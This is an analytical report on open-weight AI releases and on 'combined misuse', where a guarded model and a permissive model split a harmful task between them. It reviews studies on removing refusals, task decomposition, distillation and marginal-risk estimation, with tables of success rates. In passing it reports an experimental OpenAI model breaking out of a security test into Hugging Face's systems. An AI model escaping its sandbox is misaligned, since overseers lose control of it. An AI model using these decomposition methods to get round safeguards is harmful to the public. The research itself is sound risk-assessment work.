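# Open-weight model releases and the misuse of models in combination

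## Open-weight models and why a release cannot be taken back

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and together they hold its knowledge and abilities, so anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run or alter the model without its developer's permission. People can use a closed model only by sending requests over the internet to its developer's machines, which lets the developer monitor the traffic and cut off customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is closed, for example, while its gpt-oss-120b is open-weight. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, compares a closed model to a helper whose dealings with customers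 are controlled by a company, and an open-weight model to a helper that anyone can take home.

Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as help with a weapon or a break-in. A person who wants to misuse a model can try to get around its refusals with the help of a second model. Combined misuse means using two or more models to reach a harmful result that none of them would or could produce alone. Every release of weights permanently adds to the models that people can combine in this way.

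### Open weights and open source

Journalists and companies often call these models "open source". Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, describes the phrase as imprecise shorthand, since the developers usually keep their training data and code to themselves. The phrase comes from software, where source code is the text that programmers write to make a program. Anyone with the source code can rebuild the program, but rebuilding a model requires its training code and data, not just its weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) surveys sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative requires in its definition of open-source AI. Full releases do exist, and Mozilla's chief technology officer points to a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training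 code of a national model.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats openness as a spectrum that depends on which parts a developer releases and under what licence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public table of models, separates unrestricted open weights, such as those of GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, from open weights with restricted use, such as those of Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B. A licence may give a developer grounds to sue, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can still run them. The finer grades of openness matter little for misuse, because the weights are enough, though they matter more to a scientist who wants to repeat the training.

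### Which safeguards survive publication

Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with harm. Some are part of the service around a closed model: filters on requests and answers, checks on customers' identities, monitoring, bans, and updates when someone finds a flaw. Others are in the weights. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, or leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data so the model never learns it.

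When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses the safeguards that are part of its service. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on control over access, which the developer gives up on publication. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that whoever runs the model can trivially switch it off. Anthropic, the developer of the closed Claude models, found customers using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines,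 its developer would have had no accounts to look at.

Trained refusals do travel with the weights, but whoever holds the weights can remove them. AISI calls refusal training "often easily reversible", and safeguards hardly impeded its own tests of recent open-weight models. Anthropic altered Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and found, as Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports, that the refusals weakened while the model went on doing most of its normal tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so one might discount this, but it fits what AISI saw. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries under a single search term for such versions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. (That is a count of listings, many of which may be variants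 of the same few models, and it leaves open how many people use them.)

Good figures for the cost of removing refusals are hard to find. The cost hardly matters for most users, though, because one person does the work and the rest download the result, as Tse and colleagues also point out. They add that the largest models need a lot of computing power and skill to run and retrain, so the risk from frontier models, the most capable of the day, lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That is fair, but the barrier to any given level of ability falls over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year or less.

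Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is a more durable safeguard than training a model to refuse. A model with its refusals removed will try to answer anything, but it cannot repeat what it never learned, so an attacker would have to find the missing material and train the model on it. Casper and colleagues review studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. One such filter used less than 1% as much computing power as the training itself, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or the willingness to refuse. One group tried a version of it on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. It may also be poorly suited to some dangers, such as cyberattacks, because attacking a computer network takes largely the same knowledge as defending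 it. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough retraining on enough data, so a developer can hope only to make the work burdensome.

In this report, a guarded model refuses harmful requests, and its safeguards hold. A permissive model answers such requests because its safeguards are weak or someone has removed them. A developer can release an open-weight model that is guarded, and someone who downloads it can then make it permissive on their own computer.

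### A one-way decision

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model that then ran in ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August of that year and which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If evaluators had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its own page and published a corrected version, but it could not have corrected or withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded. Fixes to an open-weight model spread only as far as users choose to install them, and users who like the fault will not do so.

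A developer that waits can still release a model's weights later, but nobody can undo a release. The developer must also decide with what it knows at the time, although people will use the weights under conditions it has not seen. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the harness, the software around a model that lets it run code and act without supervision. Programmers keep improving harnesses after a release, and old weights will run in the new ones.

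People also talk closed models into answering harmful requests. Some developers let customers retrain closed models through the service, and researchers have used this access to bring out harmful behaviour. But the developer of a closed model can still notice misuse and respond to it.

### What openness is good for

Many of the benefits come from the same property as the risk, which is that users run an open-weight model on their own machines. A hospital or a ministry can use the model without sending its records to anyone, and no provider can change or retire it. Local control also lets people adapt a model to needs that large companies pass over. Mozilla gives the examples of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and of East African farmers who diagnose cassava leaves using a model on a phone with no signal.

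Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims against the model itself. Some safety research needs the weights because it studies what happens inside a model as it runs, and AISI relies on open weights for part of its own research. Open-weight models can also cost less to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and estimates $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Cheap models that anyone may host also put pressure on the few companies that sell the strongest closed models.

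Open-weight models also help defenders. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that when Hugging Face investigated, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. In a letter that July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that open weights broaden defensive capability in this way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the related claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

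The fullest list of benefits comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models. Yet they also say that the benefits do not settle whether a developer should publish a particular frontier model, which seems right.

### Who publishes, and how far behind

At the end of 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot publishes the Kimi models, Z.ai the GLM series, DeepSeek its V4 models and Alibaba many of its Qwen models, though Alibaba offers some of the larger ones only as a service. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla figures that Hall cites. In the United States, Meta published the large Llama 3.1 in 2024 but released Muse Spark only as a service in April 2026. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched the closed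 GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, GPT-5 scores 150 and gpt-oss-120b scores 141. Google DeepMind publishes the Gemma models, and Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Mistral, in France, is the best-known European publisher.

The lag between open-weight and closed models is usually measured in time, by taking an open-weight model's score on a test and finding the date when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this on 3 December with an index that the firm Artificial Analysis keeps for comparisons over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. A lag therefore needs to be reported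 with a date, since it differs depending on whether it is measured at the open-weight model's release or at a later date.

Other groups have applied the same idea to different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of it for computer security alone. Mozilla used data on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human.

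| Source | Date | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks, two Chinese models | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
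| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber capability, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 6 months (Amazon Ergo) |

The best open-weight models seem to be three or four months behind the best closed models on general ability, and somewhat further behind on cyber tasks. The range of "four to seven" months for cyber tasks comes from two AISI tests. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or persistence. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured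 a cyber gap of six to ten months. It is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing, because Barry's later figure comes from a different index.

The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that holds for current models, the four-month gap could be seven or eight months. Part of the difference may come from how the models are tested, though, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may serve them in degraded form. The gap could also be larger because closed developers may have reached a given score in private well before they released a model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was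 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

However, AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The scores are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.6 scored 152 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159, but their margins of error overlap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months if limits on chip exports take effect and closed developers stop rivals from training on their models' answers. This is a guess from news reports, and nobody has measured such a gap yet.

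### The question for a release

AISI sees the lag as time to prepare, a few months in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before comparable abilities become available without the same safeguards. That makes sense if misuse requires a single open-weight model that can do the whole job, but misuse may not require one. Someone could use a guarded frontier model for requests that look harmless and a permissive model for what the first one refuses. Researchers have run experiments to test how far this can go. A gap in one model's knowledge is also less of an obstacle when another model can fill it.

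A developer who tests a new model alone will not see how it could be misused in combination with other models, and those other models will change after the release. Closed models improve every few months, other developers publish new weights, and weights released in 2026 will still run alongside the models of 2028. If misuse can involve several models, what must a developer assess before releasing another?

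## How misuse can be split between two models

Developers need a precise definition of combined misuse before they can test for it. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) sets one out as a threat model and reports four experiments with models current in spring 2024. A revised version appeared under the same title at the International Conference on Machine Learning (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025). It reports the same experiments but adds a definition of safety and a fuller reply to the main objection.

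### The threat model

In this setup, a person has access to a set of models, M, and wants an output with some harmful property, such as a program that breaks into a computer. A test r gives r(o) = 1 if an output o has the property and r(o) = 0 if it does not. At turn n, the person reads the transcript τ, which holds every earlier request, the model that received it and the answer. They then pick a model mₙ and write a request xₙ, and the model returns an output oₙ = mₙ(xₙ). If r(oₙ) = 1, the person has succeeded. Otherwise they take another turn, and they fail after N turns without success. An adversary is a rule for choosing the next request and model, a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ).

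If M contains only one model, this describes ordinary misuse, so the usual practice of testing a model alone covers only that case. More models help the adversary only when they are good at different things. Jones and colleagues study models that differ in ability and in willingness to do harm, but note that models could also complement each other by having different tools or information.

Jones and colleagues argue that many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A guarded frontier model will do the hard part, because nothing in the request is objectionable, and a permissive model can manage the easy part. The guarded model's safeguards work as its developer intended, so there is no flaw to fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people can also use open-weight models to look for flaws in similar closed models. In that case,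 a developer who learns of a flaw can try to fix it.

The paper does not estimate how many harmful tasks divide this way. Presumably some do not, because the hard part reveals its purpose and the guarded model refuses to do it.

In the published version, Jones and colleagues use the "safe" in their title for a model that fails to accomplish a given task by itself, since developers usually test each model by itself. This covers both a guarded model that refuses and a permissive model that tries and fails. They rejected defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce harmful outputs. Under that definition, a spell-checker would be unsafe because it corrects any text, while a new frontier model would be safe even if it made today's open-weight models far more dangerous.

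### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) made the underlying argument before the experiments, about a single model with a filter on its answers. The paper represents a harmful text w as w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ), where the e's are pieces and S is the structure, or the knowledge of how the pieces fit together. Each piece may be harmless. If the user asks for the pieces in separate conversations, the filter can check each one, but it has no access to the others or to S. So even a filter that guarantees every answer is acceptable can't guarantee anything about what the user builds from them.

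Job fraud is a simple example. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a threat report on people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each step of recruitment. The applicants asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do.

Taken literally, though, the argument implies that any useful model can supply any harmful text, since it will print the letters that make up the text. But a person who assembles a text letter by letter has to know it already and so learns nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues raise this point themselves. Their adversary must know the structure and which harmless requests to make, and they think the practical risk has to be judged case by case. A guarded model can help a great deal if most of the difficulty lies in getting the pieces,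 but if it lies in knowing what to ask for and how to put the answers together, the model helps only people who hardly needed it.

A permissive model weakens that limit. It can supply some of the structure and write the pieces that a guarded model would refuse, so the user needs to know less. This is the main point Jones and colleagues add to the earlier argument, and it is why open-weight models matter to that argument.

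Glukhov and colleagues think defence against such divided requests is futile in most cases, and they do not expect better filters to solve the problem. They would treat misuse as a matter of computer security and limit it by controlling access and monitoring users. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues that even a model that withstands every direct attack gives a false sense of safety, because knowledge is interdependent and much of it has both good and bad uses. Evaluators would have to consider what a person could infer from a model's answers, and defences designed to limit those inferences would make the model less useful to legitimate users.

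Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil. They give the example of a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a link or an attachment. Its text can be identical to that of an ordinary business email, and the harm lies in whatever the link leads to, which the model never receives. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. They argue that whether a use is safe depends on its context, so nobody can settle the question by examining the model. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, objects that some precautions do belong in the model and that deciding which ones takes judgement. The disagreement seems to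 be mostly one of emphasis, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse has some use.

They also infer, less convincingly, that if the defences have to sit outside the model, open and closed releases might not differ much in safety. But they grant that monitoring is an advantage of closed models, and that advantage matters a lot in combined misuse. Jones and colleagues observe that anyone trying to detect such misuse sees only the harmless requests to the guarded model, which makes detection hard, though perhaps not hopeless.

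### What the adversary has to lack

The threat model is meaningful only if the adversary wants some outputs that they cannot produce alone. Otherwise, someone who had already written a harmful program could ask any model to repeat it, and the output would pass the test r. That person would count as having misused the model even though they gained nothing from it.

Jones and colleagues describe two situations in which that holds. The first is automation, where a person may be able to write one harmful program but wants thousands, so they must fix a strategy in advance and let it run without their help. The second is a future in which models are better than people at the task, so no human adversary could do it unaided. The experiments are mainly about automation, though some of the tasks would be hard for most people, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the results without help from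 a language model.

The same concern explains the two baselines. In the first, one model gets the whole task in one step. If it succeeds, nobody needs a second model. In the other, one model does the whole task in parts. This baseline is needed because dividing a task can help even a single model, by making each step easier or less likely to provoke a refusal. The combination must beat both baselines to show that the second model contributed anything.

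### The four experiments

The guarded text models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from least to most capable. The permissive ones, all open-weight, were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and two models from Mistral, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. For images, Jones and colleagues paired OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which is closed and guarded, with the open Stable Diffusion v1.5. They used all the models as published and did not remove any refusals.

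In the first experiment, the models were asked to write programs that do an ordinary job but contain a deliberate security flaw. There were 300 cases, made from 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. The second had 130 hacking tasks, each requiring one script, or short program. In the third, the models were asked for nude images of adults in three sets of scenes. In the fourth, they wrote short posts meant to lower a particular reader's opinion of a politician, and GPT-4 played the reader. The researchers decided beforehand how to divide the work for the code and the images, but left that to the permissive model for the scripts and the posts.

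The table gives success rates in per cent. For the guarded model, it shows the better of the two baselines, except for DALL-E 3, which had only the one-step baseline.

| Task (cases) | Permissive and guarded model | Permissive alone, one step | Permissive alone, divided | Guarded alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code (300) | Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Flawed code (300) | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 24.3 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
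| Flawed code (300) | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 25.3 | 16.3 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| Hacking scripts (130) | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Hacking scripts (130) | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Images, everyday activities (100) | Stable Diffusion v1.5, DALL-E 3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 |
| Images, unrealistic settings (100) | Stable Diffusion v1.5, DALL-E 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
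| Images, yoga (100) | Stable Diffusion v1.5, DALL-E 3 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 54.0 |
| Persuasion, one reader (100) | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 47.3 | 68.0 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
| Persuasion, two readers at once (100) | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 17.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 33.7 |

The first row is the clearest case. Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus almost never succeeded alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Opus failed alone because it refused every request. Llama 2 70B lacked the ability to do the task alone, and Opus supplied that ability when the two were combined. Llama 2 70B refused nearly half of the requests when it got the task in one step. When it got the task in parts, it refused only 3% but still produced a working result in only 3% of cases.

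For the hacking scripts, successes rose from 14 (10.8%) to 28 (21.5%). The increase is probably real, but it is only 14 scripts. Claude 3 Haiku, which refused less often than the larger Claude 3 models, reached 10.8% alone when it did the task in parts. Jones and colleagues' statement that no model except Mixtral reached 4% alone is therefore true only of the one-step baseline.

The persuasion experiment shows why the second baseline is needed. With one reader, success rose by 24 points, but 21 of them came from dividing the task while still using only Mistral 7B. Claude 3 Opus added fewer than four points, which is within the margin of error. With two readers, where the posts had to work on both, Opus accounted for about half of a 16-point gain. Jones and colleagues give the benefit of combining as 5% and 33%, but these are relative increases over the divided baseline, not percentage points.

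### Which partners helped

Jones and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as either the guarded or the permissive model improves. Their evidence for the guarded model is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Llama 2 70B paired with Claude 3 Haiku, the least capable Claude, produced flawed code in 39% of cases. Replacing Haiku with Opus raised the rate to 43%, and each figure has an error of about three points. Opus was the best partner for four of the five permissive models on this task, so there may well be a trend, but most of the benefit came from having any guarded partner.

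The differences between permissive partners are much larger and harder to predict, because neither a model's size nor its score when used alone indicated how well it would work in a pair. Mistral 7B and Mixtral produced flawed code about equally often alone. With Opus, the smaller Mistral 7B reached 50%, the best result of any pair, and Mixtral only 31%. On hacking scripts Mixtral did better, and Mistral 7B never exceeded 6% with any partner.

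The results depended on how often a model refused as well as how capable it was. Combined with Opus, Llama 2 13B succeeded on 4% of the flawed-code tasks, compared with 10% for the smaller Llama 2 7B. This was probably because Llama 2 13B refused 84% of the requests even in combination, while the smaller model refused 45%. Since anyone with the weights can remove refusals, a determined person could probably have achieved a higher success rate with Llama 2 13B than the researchers did. Jones and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they tried only simple strategies, which they fixed in advance.

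### How far to trust the results

GPT-4 read the code and scripts and decided whether they worked. No security experts checked its verdicts, because expert labels for 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Jones and colleagues argue that careless mistakes by GPT-4 would affect single models and combinations alike, and that a bias towards combinations is unlikely. For the scripts, they say, the permissive model wrote the final program either way, so GPT-4 had no obvious reason to favour one condition. This argument is less convincing for the flawed code, where Claude wrote much of the final program and may have made it look more professional. The image experiment is a better check, because the researchers labelled every picture themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced it. The combination won clearly in all three sets of images.

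The tasks were synthetic too. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming problems and the hacking tasks, and the researchers found the sets slightly less varied than human-written ones would have been. Opus may also have an advantage on problems it wrote. In the persuasion experiment, the readers whose opinions changed were simulations of fake accounts run by a Russian disinformation operation, so I would put little weight on it as evidence about persuasion.

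The results also only partly fit the paper's title. Mistral 7B and Mixtral wrote working flawed code alone in about a quarter of cases, so they were hardly safe by the paper's own definition. Only two pairs match the title, Llama 2 70B with Claude and the two image models. Overall, the experiments make it credible that two models can do together what neither could do alone. The researchers ran the guarded models in April and May 2024, so the exact percentages should not be applied to today's models.

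The main objection is that a person might do better by attacking the guarded model directly, tricking it into answering the harmful request. Jones and colleagues concede this: they made only weak attempts at such attacks and think stronger ones might have beaten the combinations on some tasks. In the published version they call the point largely irrelevant, because their results show that an adversary of fixed skill gains from a second model, and this will remain true even if developers make direct attacks difficult or impossible. That is a fair answer about the future, but which method is more dangerous at present depends on how well guarded the model is.

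### Newer models

Brown and colleagues made the comparison needed to test the objection, using models from 2025. They paired a small open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, with each of seven guarded models and tested them on 50 harmful multiple-choice questions in biology. For each guarded model, they measured how often it answered correctly when asked outright, how often it did so under four kinds of direct attack, and how often the pair succeeded by dividing the task. Every method was allowed the same number of requests. In one version of the divided method, they first trained the model that divides the task to do it better. This version scored higher than the one without that training for every guarded model except o3-mini. The table shows the best result of each kind in per cent.

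| Guarded model | Asked outright | Best direct attack | Task divided with Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 |

For four of the seven models, a direct attack did at least as well as dividing the task, so the objection was right about much of what was on sale in 2025. GPT-5, the important exception, resisted direct attacks far better than the others, and dividing the task produced more than two and a half times as many correct answers as the best direct attack. If developers keep making direct attacks harder, combined misuse will become relatively more attractive, much as Jones and colleagues expected. However, GPT-5 answered only 48% of the pieces of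 the divided tasks, so some of the supposedly harmless requests must have looked suspicious.

However, the design favours the combination. Brown and colleagues started with 4,800 generated questions and kept the roughly 1% that guarded models refused and weak models usually got wrong. This was reasonable, because a question that a weak model can answer cannot be used to test whether a stronger one helps. But the results apply only to questions chosen so that neither partner would do well alone, and they do not measure how common such questions are. No expert confirmed the answers; a question counted as answerable if three strong models agreed on it. Choosing the right option is also very different from doing something dangerous in a laboratory.

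This is the closest to a replication of the 2024 experiments, but it tests knowledge, whereas they tested finished work. Nobody seems to have published a replication with 2026 models, whether guarded or open-weight. The evidence that misuse can be split this way is therefore stronger than the evidence for any current estimate of the size of the threat.

There is some evidence that people already use models in combination. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that the company was increasingly banning actors who appeared to use several AI models. A likely Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts for what seemed to be another company's video generator. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for help with phishing and looked into automating more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) repeated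 the general observation.

However, actors who use two models do not necessarily gain anything that neither would provide alone. OpenAI could not confirm whether the Chinese-language group went on to automate anything, or with which model. Ben Nimmo, who leads its investigations, told reporters that the actors mostly improved tactics they already had, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). A company like OpenAI can observe only how its own models are used in such an operation. The reports make it plausible that actors combine models, but they do not establish what effect this has.

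### Training one model on another's answers

In the experiments so far, the person has to return to the guarded model for each new task. Brown and colleagues did train the model that divided the tasks, but it still lacked the knowledge to answer the questions alone. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open-weight model on harmless answers from a guarded model can also make it more capable. In their tests, this recovered about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. The open model keeps what it gained from this training even if the person's account with the guarded model is closed.

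Companies also train on each other's models for commercial reasons, and on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a normal way to make smaller, cheaper models. Anthropic says these three developers broke its terms by using it to copy Claude's abilities in areas such as coding and reasoning.

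This allegation comes from a competitor of the three developers. Anthropic says it traced the accounts with high confidence through technical records, and in some cases through what other companies had observed. It does not allege that the developers were seeking harmful abilities. It argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that publishing their weights would spread the abilities without those safeguards. The first claim is plausible, since a developer who copies coding skill has no need to copy refusals, but Anthropic's statement includes no tests of the copied models. If the allegation is true, developers are already using closed models to improve the permissive models that people will later pair with them.

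### What changes as permissive models improve

A permissive model needs less help as it becomes more capable. In the code experiment, Llama 2 70B could do almost nothing alone, and working with Opus added 39 points to its better baseline. Mistral 7B, which already managed 24%, gained 25 points, and Mixtral, which managed about the same, gained only 6. An open-weight model that can do the whole task and does not refuse does not need a guarded partner, so the problem is again the misuse of a single model.

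But a permissive model can also be too weak to make use of help. On the hacking scripts, the stronger Mixtral gained 11 points from its partner, while Mistral 7B gained at most 4. A guarded model may therefore help most with tasks just beyond what the permissive model can do alone. This is a guess from a handful of pairs, but it would explain why neither the strongest nor the weakest permissive model always gains the most.

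If it is right, this middle range shifts to harder tasks as models improve. Much of what was hard in 2024 no longer is. Brown and colleagues found that most of the models they tried, including fairly weak ones, scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a widely used misuse test. The open-weight models of late 2026 are only months behind the frontier and could almost certainly write the short programs in the 2024 experiments without Claude 3. If those experiments were repeated today, combining models might bring hardly any gain, because the permissive model would succeed alone.

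Such a result would be easy to misread, because the gain from a second model (the pair's success rate minus that of the permissive model alone) can shrink to nothing while both rates rise. For example, if the permissive model's rate rose from 3% to a hypothetical 60% and the pair's from 43% to a hypothetical 65%, the gain would fall from 40 percentage points to 5 even though far more misuse would succeed. A developer therefore needs both rates, and has to work out separately how much of the rise is due to its own release.

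## Working out how much risk one more release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the difference between the risk people face once a model is out and the risk they would face if its developer had withheld it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that developers find this easier to estimate than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence on how likely they are. But the estimate depends on the baseline, which is what people are assumed to have already. When people can combine models, the baseline has to include the models they could use with the new one as well as those that compete with it.

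### Six steps from a threat to an estimate

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from computer security to open-weight models. The analyst first specifies the threat, including the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is, since a lone hacker and a government have different means. The analyst then assesses the risk that exists without open-weight models and the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws, before looking for evidence that open-weight models add risk. A model adds little risk by repeating what is in Wikipedia or by writing phishing emails that existing filters would catch. The analyst then considers how easily people could improve the defences, and finally states the assumptions behind the estimate, such as how fast models will improve.

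Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Turning photographs into sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
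| Existing defences | Defenders run similar tools and pay outsiders to report flaws | Platforms take down known images |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of success with an open model | Many real cases, some made by people with no special skill |
| Ease of defence | Models help defenders too, who have better access to their own systems | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
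| Main assumption | Defenders keep getting the best tools and use them | People will go on misusing the models already published |

They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a considerable amount in the second. Their conclusion about software flaws relied on a lack of evidence in February 2024, so it should not be applied to the much more capable models of late 2026. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They said this did not make those studies wrong, only insufficient to establish an added risk.

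The method puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a release is risky. This works well for a technology with a track record, but less well for a new model, because nobody has had time to misuse it yet.

### When the baseline is a set of models

Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including a hypothetical one in which the developer offers the same model only as a service. They warn against assuming that this would be safe, because a service's safeguards can fail too. In these comparisons, the other model is a substitute for the new one, which lowers the marginal risk of the release. But people may also be able to use another model alongside the new one, and that can raise the risk.

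A formula can cover both effects. Let S be the set of models that people can already use, and let v(S) be the highest success rate that testers reach on some harmful task with any tested use of those models, alone or together. A new model m then adds

v(S ∪ {m}) − v(S),

where S ∪ {m} is the old set with m included. If S is empty, v(S) is what people manage without any model. Adding a model can never lower v, because people are free to ignore it.

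For a small example, I use the 2024 results of the flawed-code experiment by Jones and colleagues. The calculations below are mine. I set v of the empty set to zero because the attacker in that experiment wants many programs without writing any by hand.

Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in 3.3% of cases and Claude 3 Opus alone in none, but together they succeeded in 42.7%. The table shows how many percentage points each model adds, depending on which one people had first.

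| Order | Llama 2 70B adds | Claude 3 Opus adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama first | 3.3 | 39.4 | 42.7 |
| Opus first | 42.7 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Average | 23.0 | 19.7 | 42.7 |

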